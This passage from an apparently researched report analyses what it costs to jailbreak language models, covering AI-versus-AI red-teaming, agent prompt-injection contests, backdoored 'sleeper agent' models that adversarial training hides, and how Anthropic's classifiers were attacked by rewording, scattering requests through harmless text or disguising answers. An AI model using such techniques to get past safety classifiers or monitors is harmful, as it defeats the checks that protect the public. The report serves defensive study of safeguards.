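If $s$ were 0.5, the developer would have to quadruple its spending to double the attacker's. The exponent was worse for the developer when the attack was new. But attacks on larger models cost more at every level of training, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will cost more than defending it. Part of the increase is the expense of running a larger model, as Ehghaghi and colleagues also found.

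### AI models as attackers

Capability helps attackers too. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had AI models try to jailbreak each other in more than 600 pairings, with 29 different targets. They first trained the attackers not to refuse, since a model with safety training often won't take part. Each attacker used up to four methods, including PAIR, and had up to 25 tries at each harmful request.

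They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were harder to break. If $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, the gap between them is

$$\delta=\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t),\qquad\text{where}\quad\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For a typical target, the attack success rate $R$ then followed

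$$\operatorname{logit}(R)=1.73\,\delta-0.79.$$

Panfilov and colleagues used this formula to forecast how human attackers would fare against future models, assuming that a human would score 89.8% on the exam. It gives these success rates:

| Target's exam score | Human attacker's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

If this is right, human attackers will become much less effective as models improve, even if developers learn nothing from earlier jailbreaks. But an exam score is a crude measure of skill at attacking. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, which their automated attackers didn't do. A small model can also specialise in attacking. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, describes attackers with only a billion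 weights that learned to jailbreak much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues reply that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

The forecast also leaves out people who use AI to help them attack. A deployed model can become easier to break even if its defences stay the same, because the models available to attackers improve. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to retest their existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

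Four of the 29 targets, three versions of Meta's Llama 2 and the smallest original Llama 3, were far more robust than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's tendency to refuse even harmless requests and Llama 3's adversarial training may explain this. Heavy safety training evidently held off attackers much more capable than the model. But later Llama models fell back to the general trend, which Meta may have accepted in exchange for fewer needless refusals.

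### Reasoning models with simple instructions

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as attackers. They chose commercially or openly available models and used them without removing their refusals. They gave each one written instructions and had it pursue 70 harmful requests in ten-turn conversations with nine target models.

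Their headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a fully harmful answer in at least one of the 36 pairings. Rates for individual targets varied widely. Claude 4 Sonnet gave such answers to 2.86% of the requests across all four attackers, GPT-4o to 61.43% and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests to the models directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave a fully harmful answer only 4.28% of the time. Three AI judges scored the answers and agreed only moderately on individual cases, so small differences between models may not mean much.

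Size alone did not make a model an effective attacker. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests, but Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 12.86%, largely because it kept revealing its plans to the target or lost track of its role as the attacker. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

This changes what a developer can infer from years of hobbyist attacks. The people in Li and colleagues' study were experienced red-teamers, whereas anyone can paste instructions into a reasoning model. If the model gives a hobbyist much of an expert's skill, the defences will face stronger attacks even from the same people. The developer would at least see more of those attacks before states use them, which helps the case for early deployment.

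### Capability or investment

In Panfilov and colleagues' data, excluding the four early Llama models, the target model's exam score accounted for 83% of the variation in how easily the best attack broke it. The figure was very different in a contest with human attackers.

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and UK AISI invited people to attack 22 leading models acting as agents in 44 simulated jobs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. UK AISI compared the results with scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, and found that capability, measured this way, accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). For instance, o3-mini and o4-mini were about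 equally capable but differed greatly in robustness.

Both figures could be right. Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from a model with a billion weights to OpenAI's o3, while the contest used only leading models. When models differ less in capability, those differences can explain less of the variation in results. Panfilov and colleagues also used AI models as attackers, and the best targets were far more capable than those attackers. The most capable models of early 2025 had no such lead over the people who attacked them in the contest.

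UK AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them. A low $R^2$ can't establish this, since other factors might explain the rest of the variation. A comparison within one model is better evidence because it holds the model's capability constant. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reports that its experts took about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, and about ten minutes for other harmful topics on the same model. The developer had put far more work into the biological safeguards. The subject may explain some of the difference, since UK AISI notes that topics with few innocent uses are easier to block. Between two models released six months apart, the time needed for a biological jailbreak rose from ten minutes to over seven hours, which Davies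 also attributes to targeted investment.

But investment includes hiring experts and building classifiers before release, as well as fixing jailbreaks that the public finds. UK AISI's reading is therefore consistent with early deployment having helped a lot or hardly at all.

### Newer models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan contest with 13 newer models, 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts. Most attacks had to make the model do something harmful and hide this from its user. The correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was −0.31, and its square, 0.096, is almost the same as the earlier $R^2$.

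With only 13 models, this is weak support for UK AISI's view. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be between about −0.74 and 0.29, so more capable models might be much harder to attack or slightly easier. Comparing individual models is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar GPQA scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded 8.5% of the time and attacks on Kimi 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

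Comparing models from the same developer removes some differences in training and investment. The Claude and Gemini figures below come from Dziemian and colleagues, and the Qwen figures from Xu and colleagues. VentureBeat reported OpenAI's robustness scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which are converted to attack success rates in the table. The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

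| Older or less capable model | Newer or more capable model | Attack success rate | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.3% → 0.5% | Contest attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 45% → 16% | Replayed contest attacks |
| GPT-5.4-thinking | GPT-5.5 | 0.2% → 3.7% | Known prompt injections |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94% → 3.77% | Indirect prompt injections |
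| Qwen2.5-Max | Qwen3-235B | 35.1% → 61.8% | Average of 13 jailbreak methods |

The attack success rate fell in two of the comparisons and rose in three. The improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is partly an effect of the test, because contestants had built some of the replayed attacks against the older model and none against the newer one. The Qwen comparison may favor the older model, because users can reach Qwen2.5-Max only through its developer's service, which may add filters, while Qwen3's weights are public. Still, one adaptive attack that never worked on Qwen2.5-Max worked on Qwen3 95% of the time. A developer can't assume that a more capable model will be at least as robust as its predecessor.

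Extra reasoning doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks either. Replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time when it reasoned first and 35% of the time when it didn't. In the 2025 contest, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and made almost no difference to o3-mini.

The most hopeful sign that robustness carries over to later models is that Claude models were the most robust group in both contests, although Anthropic had replaced all of them in between. This fits the idea that an organisation can get better at defence and apply its skills to each new model. But the contest scores are equally consistent with a company having to do the same work again to protect each model.

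By autumn 2026, attacks from Gray Swan's contests succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). Gray Swan had shared the attacks from its later contest with the developers whose models they targeted, so old attacks may have helped protect new models. But the contestants' prompts are static attacks when someone replays them on a later model, and Nasr and colleagues' experiments showed how misleading good results against static attacks can be. The 2026 paper found only one adaptive attacker that outsiders could freely run, and it rarely succeeded even against older models. Its low success rate could reflect strong defences or a poor attacker. The paper argues that more capable models might remain vulnerable to more complex attacks that develop alongside them.

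### Attacks that work on weaker models

Attacks carry over unevenly between models. Xu and colleagues built attacks against four models and tried them on three others. For three of the 13 methods, the attacks worked better on average against the new models than against their original targets. This is probably because attackers have to write stronger prompts against a well-defended model, and those prompts may succeed against a model with weaker defences even if they fail against the original target.

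The effect is easy to exaggerate because Xu and colleagues measure it as a ratio, dividing an attack's success rate on the new model by its rate on the original one. An attack that works 2% of the time on a robust original model and 10% of the time on a new one scores 5, although it usually fails on both. The method with the highest average ratio, 2.62, succeeded on only 11.4% of requests to the new models.

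Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in their contest, and these worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked on Opus. Contestants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have increased the number of attacks that worked on more than one model.

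This agrees with Jain and colleagues' smaller experiment, in which attacks on the stronger model also transferred better. A developer therefore learns most from the rare attacks that succeed against its most robust system, and it may need skilled attackers to find them. Public contests can attract skilled attackers, but they have little reason to do their best work on an early model that anyone can break.

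Old attacks remain useful when models share weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found similar patterns of vulnerability in models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The contest's attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not part of it. A developer can therefore use attacks on one model to anticipate weaknesses in its successor, unless the successor already resists them.

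### A weakness that training hid

Adversarial training can also remove visible failures without fixing the underlying weakness. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted flaws when it gave 2024.

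*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises work by Hubinger and colleagues in which neither ordinary safety training nor adversarial training reliably removed the behaviour. The models behaved much like normal ones without the trigger, but their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when it was present. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so inputs that merely resembled it stopped causing bad behaviour. A developer testing with those inputs would have seen the problem disappear. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a "dangerous false impression of safety".

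Training a model on hobbyists' jailbreaks could mislead a developer in a similar way if the model learned to reject only those inputs and still complied with an expert's. But Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors on purpose, by training the models to behave well without the trigger and badly with it. Ordinary jailbreaks exploit unintended gaps, and training on one jailbreak may well close other gaps too, as it did in Peng and colleagues' experiment. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that adversarial training can hide a weakness, but not how often this happens with jailbreaks or whether models become deceptive without being trained to.

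Other researchers have since planted the same kind of backdoor in an open model with 8 billion weights. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used that model to test ways of detecting a backdoor from the model's answers, not whether adversarial training would hide it. Detection matters when a developer builds its next model by continuing to train the old one, because the new model could inherit the backdoor along with the trained refusals. Rerunning old jailbreaks would not reveal the backdoor if nobody had found its trigger.

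## What it costs to break deployed safeguards

Most of the defences in these experiments were prototypes or single layers of a larger system. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, by contrast, are part of a commercial product and screen conversations with the company's Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bounty hunters, members of the public and government experts have attacked versions of them, which makes it possible to follow one defence as its attackers get stronger.

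### Training from written rules

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful side includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless side includes explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they turn this list into training data:

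1. A language model without any training to refuse writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software varies these examples by translating them, rewording them or disguising them with known jailbreak techniques.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks.
4. The researchers add harmless conversations, so that the classifiers don't learn to block too much.

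They then train two classifiers on the data. One reads the user's message, and the other reads Claude's answer while Claude is still writing it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability $p$ that the full answer will turn out to be harmful. If the answer has tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$, and $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, training minimises

$$\lambda L_{\text{text}}+\sum_{k=1}^{T} L_{\text{class}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_1,\dots,t_k)\big).$$

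The sum penalises wrong estimates at every point in the answer. The other term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the classifier good at predicting ordinary text, which stabilises training. In use, the system cuts the answer off as soon as the estimate passes a threshold.

Most of this training data comes from a description of forbidden subjects, so Anthropic can prepare for a new kind of misuse before anyone attempts it. But the methods used to disguise requests in the data still come largely from known jailbreaks.

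Sharma and colleagues considered a non-expert attacker who wants AI to guide them through a long scientific project. This attacker needs detailed and reliable answers to nearly every question because they can't spot errors or fill gaps themselves. A simple model by Sharma and colleagues assumes that the attacker gets a detailed answer at each step 60% of the time and only partial information otherwise. The chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten independent steps is then $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. An expert who already knows nine of the steps needs only one answer, and gets it 60% of the time. The same imperfect defence can therefore work well against a novice but poorly against an expert, even if both are equally good at jailbreaking.

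### Bounty hunters and the public

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. Of the 405 people it invited, about 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. No single jailbreak got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. None of the successful attacks used well-known universal jailbreaks. The best attempts mostly reworded questions until they sounded innocent, or produced very long answers that happened to satisfy the automated grader.

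Most of the protection came from the classifiers. On a sample of the participants' prompts, an unprotected model gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and Claude's trained refusals reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. But the prototype was far too strict to sell, because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

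Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog to counting only universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. His objection matters little for the novice in Sharma and colleagues' model, but a great deal for the expert who needs one missing step.

Sharma and colleagues next built classifiers that needed less computing power and refused far fewer harmless requests. They tested these on chemical-weapons questions with held-out attacks, which used techniques and disguises missing from the training data. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to below 5%. They also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of real conversations, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and use 23.7% more computing power. Classifiers trained with a greater variety of disguises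 generally did better, which agrees with what Wong and colleagues found for images. The classifiers evidently generalized beyond the attacks in their training data, but the held-out attacks were static, meaning they did not adapt to the classifiers.

For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to get a protected Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and could adjust their attacks as they went. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another jailbreak borderline universal because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer. It paid the four winners $55,000 in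 total.

The 3,700-hour total includes the time of 335 people who failed, so it should not be treated as the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. Someone hiring attackers at random would have to pay for those failures, but an organisation that can recruit people like the four winners would pay for far fewer hours. Participants spent about 11 hours each on average.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when normally it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the defences. These obstacles would hinder hobbyists more than a well-resourced team, which can employ chemists to judge the answers and keep any jailbreak it finds secret.

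### The 2026 redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in general terms two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through a longer harmless text. Others got Claude to disguise its answer, for example by using innocent names for chemicals. Both exploited the separation between the two classifiers, since a disguised answer may look harmful only when read alongside the request.

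Participants in the public challenge had already succeeded by swapping harmful words for harmless ones, so the challenge had exposed at least part of this problem. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request, which is a more general fix than blocking those particular words. This is a good example of what early deployment is supposed to achieve, although the challenge tested a defence and didn't require Anthropic to release a dangerous model.

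The new classifier needed more compute, so Anthropic put one that needed less in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations. In the final version, this first stage is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to activations Claude already computes. Paid red-teamers attacked each version. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

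| Version | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries per high-risk jailbreak | Computing cost relative to the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 100% |
| One classifier reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 150% |
| Cheap first stage added | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 27.8% |
| Final: first stage is a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% |

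The number of queries per jailbreak almost quadrupled from the old version to the final one, but the jailbreak counts are small. At the old rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a roughly 12% chance of one or none. The versions also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between them. The reductions in computing and mistaken refusals are more certain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version uses about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4 and refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original system. These reductions make the defence easier to extend to more subjects and more users.

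Red-teamers also had more trouble finding universal jailbreaks in the newer versions. They found four against the old version and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one against the version with a single classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the version with a first stage that uses little compute. But experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort, according to a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues. The bounty programme alone would have given Anthropic no evidence that these jailbreaks existed. Against the final version, red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours.

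Some attacks on the old version also made Claude less capable. On a test of advanced science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. An attacker who gets past the classifiers gains less if the model then gives worse answers. This protection may not last. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, Adam Gleave, head of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, says that jailbreaking cut accuracy by up to 92% in an older study, but that newer work finds almost no loss for the latest models. If so, an old jailbreak could do more damage on a new model even if it works no more often.

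Anthropic can reuse the constitution, the training examples and the text classifiers with a new model. A probe reads the activations of one model, so each new model needs a new probe, though training one takes little compute. Gleave also warns that probes can weaken a layered defence if several layers depend on the same activations and so fail together. But Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and text classifier agreed less in their judgements than two text classifiers did, which should make them less likely to fail together. A developer that replaced all its text classifiers with probes would lose that advantage.

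### Months of work and many flags

In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues for UK AISI, described an automated attack that beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The attack took months to develop and about $330 in queries to run. Anthropic had designed the classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers. Because the attack set off many flags while it ran, Davies and colleagues recommend that developers monitor large batches of conversations as well as judging each one separately.

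Account bans help less when an attacker can easily spread the flags across many accounts. Gleave considers bans weak at present because people can buy new accounts cheaply from resellers, and he suggests requiring a minimum deposit. If an attack sets off 100,000 flags and the developer closes each account after 100, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts. A $20 deposit on each would add $20,000 to the cost of the attack, which would deter most hobbyists but not a state.

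### Hardening one subject at a time

UK AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, and over 7 hours on another released six months later. For the earlier model, they only had to apply an attack that was already public, which many hobbyists could also have done. For the later one, they had to invent a new attack, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to do the same. The time experts needed rose about fortyfold, so the time novices would need probably rose by even more.

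Safeguards have become harder for hobbyists to break, but this overstates how much they have improved against experts. At the time of its report, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and the answers it got with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The gain was also largely confined to biology. UK AISI reports that its experts can take much longer to break the same model's safeguards for biological misuse than for other harms. Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* put the times at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harms. A classifier trained to recognise dangerous biology isn't designed to stop requests for malware, and some developers had added extra monitoring only for biology. UK AISI found uneven coverage even within a single category of misuse, with models answering some malicious requests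 without any jailbreak.

Developers concentrated on biology for several reasons. Gleave notes that their voluntary commitments focused there, and that new safeguards take roughly a year to refine before wide use. Biology also has a clearer boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Where the boundary is unclear, a developer can also block harmless requests close to the dangerous material, but this annoys people. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. Blocking this broadly would be much more expensive in programming, because malware can closely resemble the code for an ordinary driver and developers earn much of their money from programming.

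For early deployment, this means that hardening safeguards in one subject gives little direct protection in another. A developer can reuse the methods by writing a new constitution and training new classifiers. But if a new model acquires a dangerous ability in a subject without hardened safeguards, an attacker may be able to break through in minutes instead of hours until the developer adds them.

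### FAR.AI's price comparison

In July 2026, FAR.AI tried to estimate the cost of breaking the leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from papers, forums and code repositories, and combined them into static attacks. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more.

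To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per subject and dropped those that failed on more than half. They gave the rest harder tests, ending with 72 requests per subject. Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied, stayed on topic and contained specific harmful information. Compared with human judges, the graders rarely counted a failure as a success but missed about 24% of real successes, so the results may understate how many jailbreaks worked.

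| Model | Random combinations that worked | Expert-chosen combinations that worked | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI calculated the figures for Grok and Gemini by dividing what it spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found none for the other two models, so it calculated a lower bound instead. If a share $q$ of all random combinations worked, the chance of finding none in $n$ tries would be about $e^{-qn}$, which falls to 5% when $qn$ is about 3. After 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work, and that someone searching at random would have to test more than 330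 on average. FAR.AI estimates that this would cost at least $14,200. The true cost could be slightly higher, or unlimited if no combination of these components works.

Timm and colleagues also calculated a more realistic price for an attacker who wants only one jailbreak. It has roughly the form

$$\text{cost}\approx(\text{price per query})\times(\text{queries per combination})\times(\text{combinations tried}),$$

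with an adjustment for combinations that are near-copies of each other. The attacker screens each combination on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred.

| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
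| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Hacking | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

Even the weaker models withstood this search on biology, which fits UK AISI's finding that developers harden that subject first. Their developers evidently knew how to build stronger safeguards but hadn't applied them to other subjects. Similarly, ten of the expert-chosen combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was about as vulnerable as the old one, or more so, in every other subject.

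The exact dollar amounts are not very reliable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a simple average of $24 for breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards against hacking. The more realistic method gives $206, and an attacker who skipped the screening would pay $954. Depending on the method, hacking is either the cheapest subject to break on Grok or the most expensive apart from biology. But the four models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried.

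FAR.AI published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* alongside the results. To meet it, a model must use defences that other developers already run in their products, and must reliably resist combinations of common attacks that anyone could find with few resources. The recommended defences include monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, and filtering inputs and outputs separately. A model that fails the standard is easy to break, but passing is only weak evidence that a model would resist experts, because Timm and colleagues deliberately left adaptive attacks for later versions.

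The comparison gives some support to the idea that companies get better at defence. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in the two earlier models it tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so both companies kept this level of protection when they replaced their models. Timm and colleagues attribute this protection to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. Public use was not the only source of lessons during that year, as Anthropic also had UK AISI, its American counterpart and FAR.AI attack versions of its classifiers.

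Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models, but it measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, including attempts that take several messages. In November 2026, the chance on chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. On biological weapons, it was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures can't be converted into prices like FAR.AI's, because a jailbreak that works once may not work on most requests about a subject.

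### What time and money measure

UK AISI's hours measure how long one very experienced team needs, excluding the years it spent practicing and learning from earlier attacks. FAR.AI's dollar figures cover the fees for using a model. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they exclude the work of programming it.

This matters most for automated attacks, where nearly all the cost can come at the start. If developing a tool costs $F$ and using it on one model costs $c$, then breaking $n$ models costs

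$$\frac{F}{n}+c$$

for each. Suppose a team spends $150,000 on a tool that needs $330 in queries per model. Breaking a single model costs $150,330, but breaking ten costs $15,330 each. If someone publishes the tool, the next attacker may pay only $330. Developers can change their defences and make the team do some of the work again, so the real saving would be smaller. Still, the same jailbreak can be very expensive to find and almost free to copy.

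A proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes account of this difference. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the proposal would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, separately from the cost of finding it. Ease of use matters most for open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that unskilled people can reuse one fixed attack on many requests, and that the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

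Secrecy also affects what it costs to break safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. As safeguards improve, a working jailbreak also becomes more valuable to keep secret, like an undisclosed software flaw. Developers may therefore hear about fewer of the best attacks when they most need to know about them.

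Attackers can also choose between models. If several models are equally useful for a project, the attacker only has to pay to break whichever is cheapest to break. Raising the cost of breaking Fable 5 from $14,200 to $1 million would make no difference to someone who could get the same help by breaking Grok for $102. Attackers who need the most capable model have less choice, and UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can at least delay misuse, because weaker models take a while to catch up. Others can use that time to prepare.

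### From a hobbyist's cost to a state's

FAR.AI's results allow a direct, if small, test of whether a defence that is harder for an unskilled attacker to break is also harder for an expert. Someone combining attacks at random would need about 16 tries on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone with the red-teamer's judgement would need about 1.3 tries for Grok and 2.2 for Gemini. Gemini is harder to break in both cases, but its advantage is much smaller against the expert, who would need 1.7 times as many tries for Gemini as for Grok, compared with 3.5 times for the random attacker.

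Expert-chosen attacks succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini, mostly by exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five subjects, the success rates of random and expert-chosen attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Cheap random tests are therefore a good way to find where a model is weak, but they greatly underestimate how often an expert's attacks succeed. The evidence comes from two poorly defended models and one expert, who neither tailored the attacks to a model nor adjusted them after a failure.

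The well-defended models give some reason for optimism about skilled attackers. The same expert's choices yielded nothing against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break those of a leading open model. After a decade of doubting that anyone could solve this kind of problem, Gleave now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker wants long, detailed help with something clearly harmful. For such an attack to succeed, a chatbot, unlike an image classifier, has to understand the harmful request and keep helping for thousands of words, and a monitor has to miss all of it. Cognitive Revolution quotes Gleave as saying that even a jailbroken model tends to keep discussing its harmful plans in its written reasoning, where a monitor can read them.

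Even so, weeks of expert time are cheap for a state. At $150 an hour, four 40-hour weeks cost $24,000. A random search costs $58 against Grok but more than $14,200 against Fable 5, where it may never succeed. An expert needs perhaps an hour or two to break Grok and several weeks to break Fable 5, which is still affordable.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the time and money a well-resourced attacker would need. The closest case is UK AISI's automated attack, which succeeded after a skilled team worked on it for months. But we can't tell from one success how much longer the team needed because of Anthropic's earlier hardening, which is what would count as transfer. A state could also combine methods that these tests kept separate, by having experts find a promising approach, using software to refine it and spreading the queries over thousands of accounts. The best available evidence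 is that an increase in the time and money hobbyists need predicts a proportionally smaller increase for skilled attackers. Applying this to states would mean extrapolating from attackers with weeks and thousands of dollars to attackers with years and millions.

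## Misuse of released models and the decisions that followed

Bounty hunters and government testers attack a model by invitation and tell the developer what they find, while other attackers choose their own targets and usually don't share their findings. The best-documented case of a new model being attacked by both groups is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 and withdrew three days later.

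### Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considers the model better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software. Everyone else could use Fable 5. When Fable's classifiers detect a risky request about hacking or biology, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

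Anthropic expected attacks and, in the month before the launch, doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against hacking, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Red-teamers inside and outside the company also attacked the model.

Soon after the release on 9 June, a hobbyist known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public.

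If Anthropic is right, Pliny got through one of several layers of protection, and probably the weakest. In Anthropic's earlier bounty tests, classifiers provided most of the protection and trained refusals provided little.

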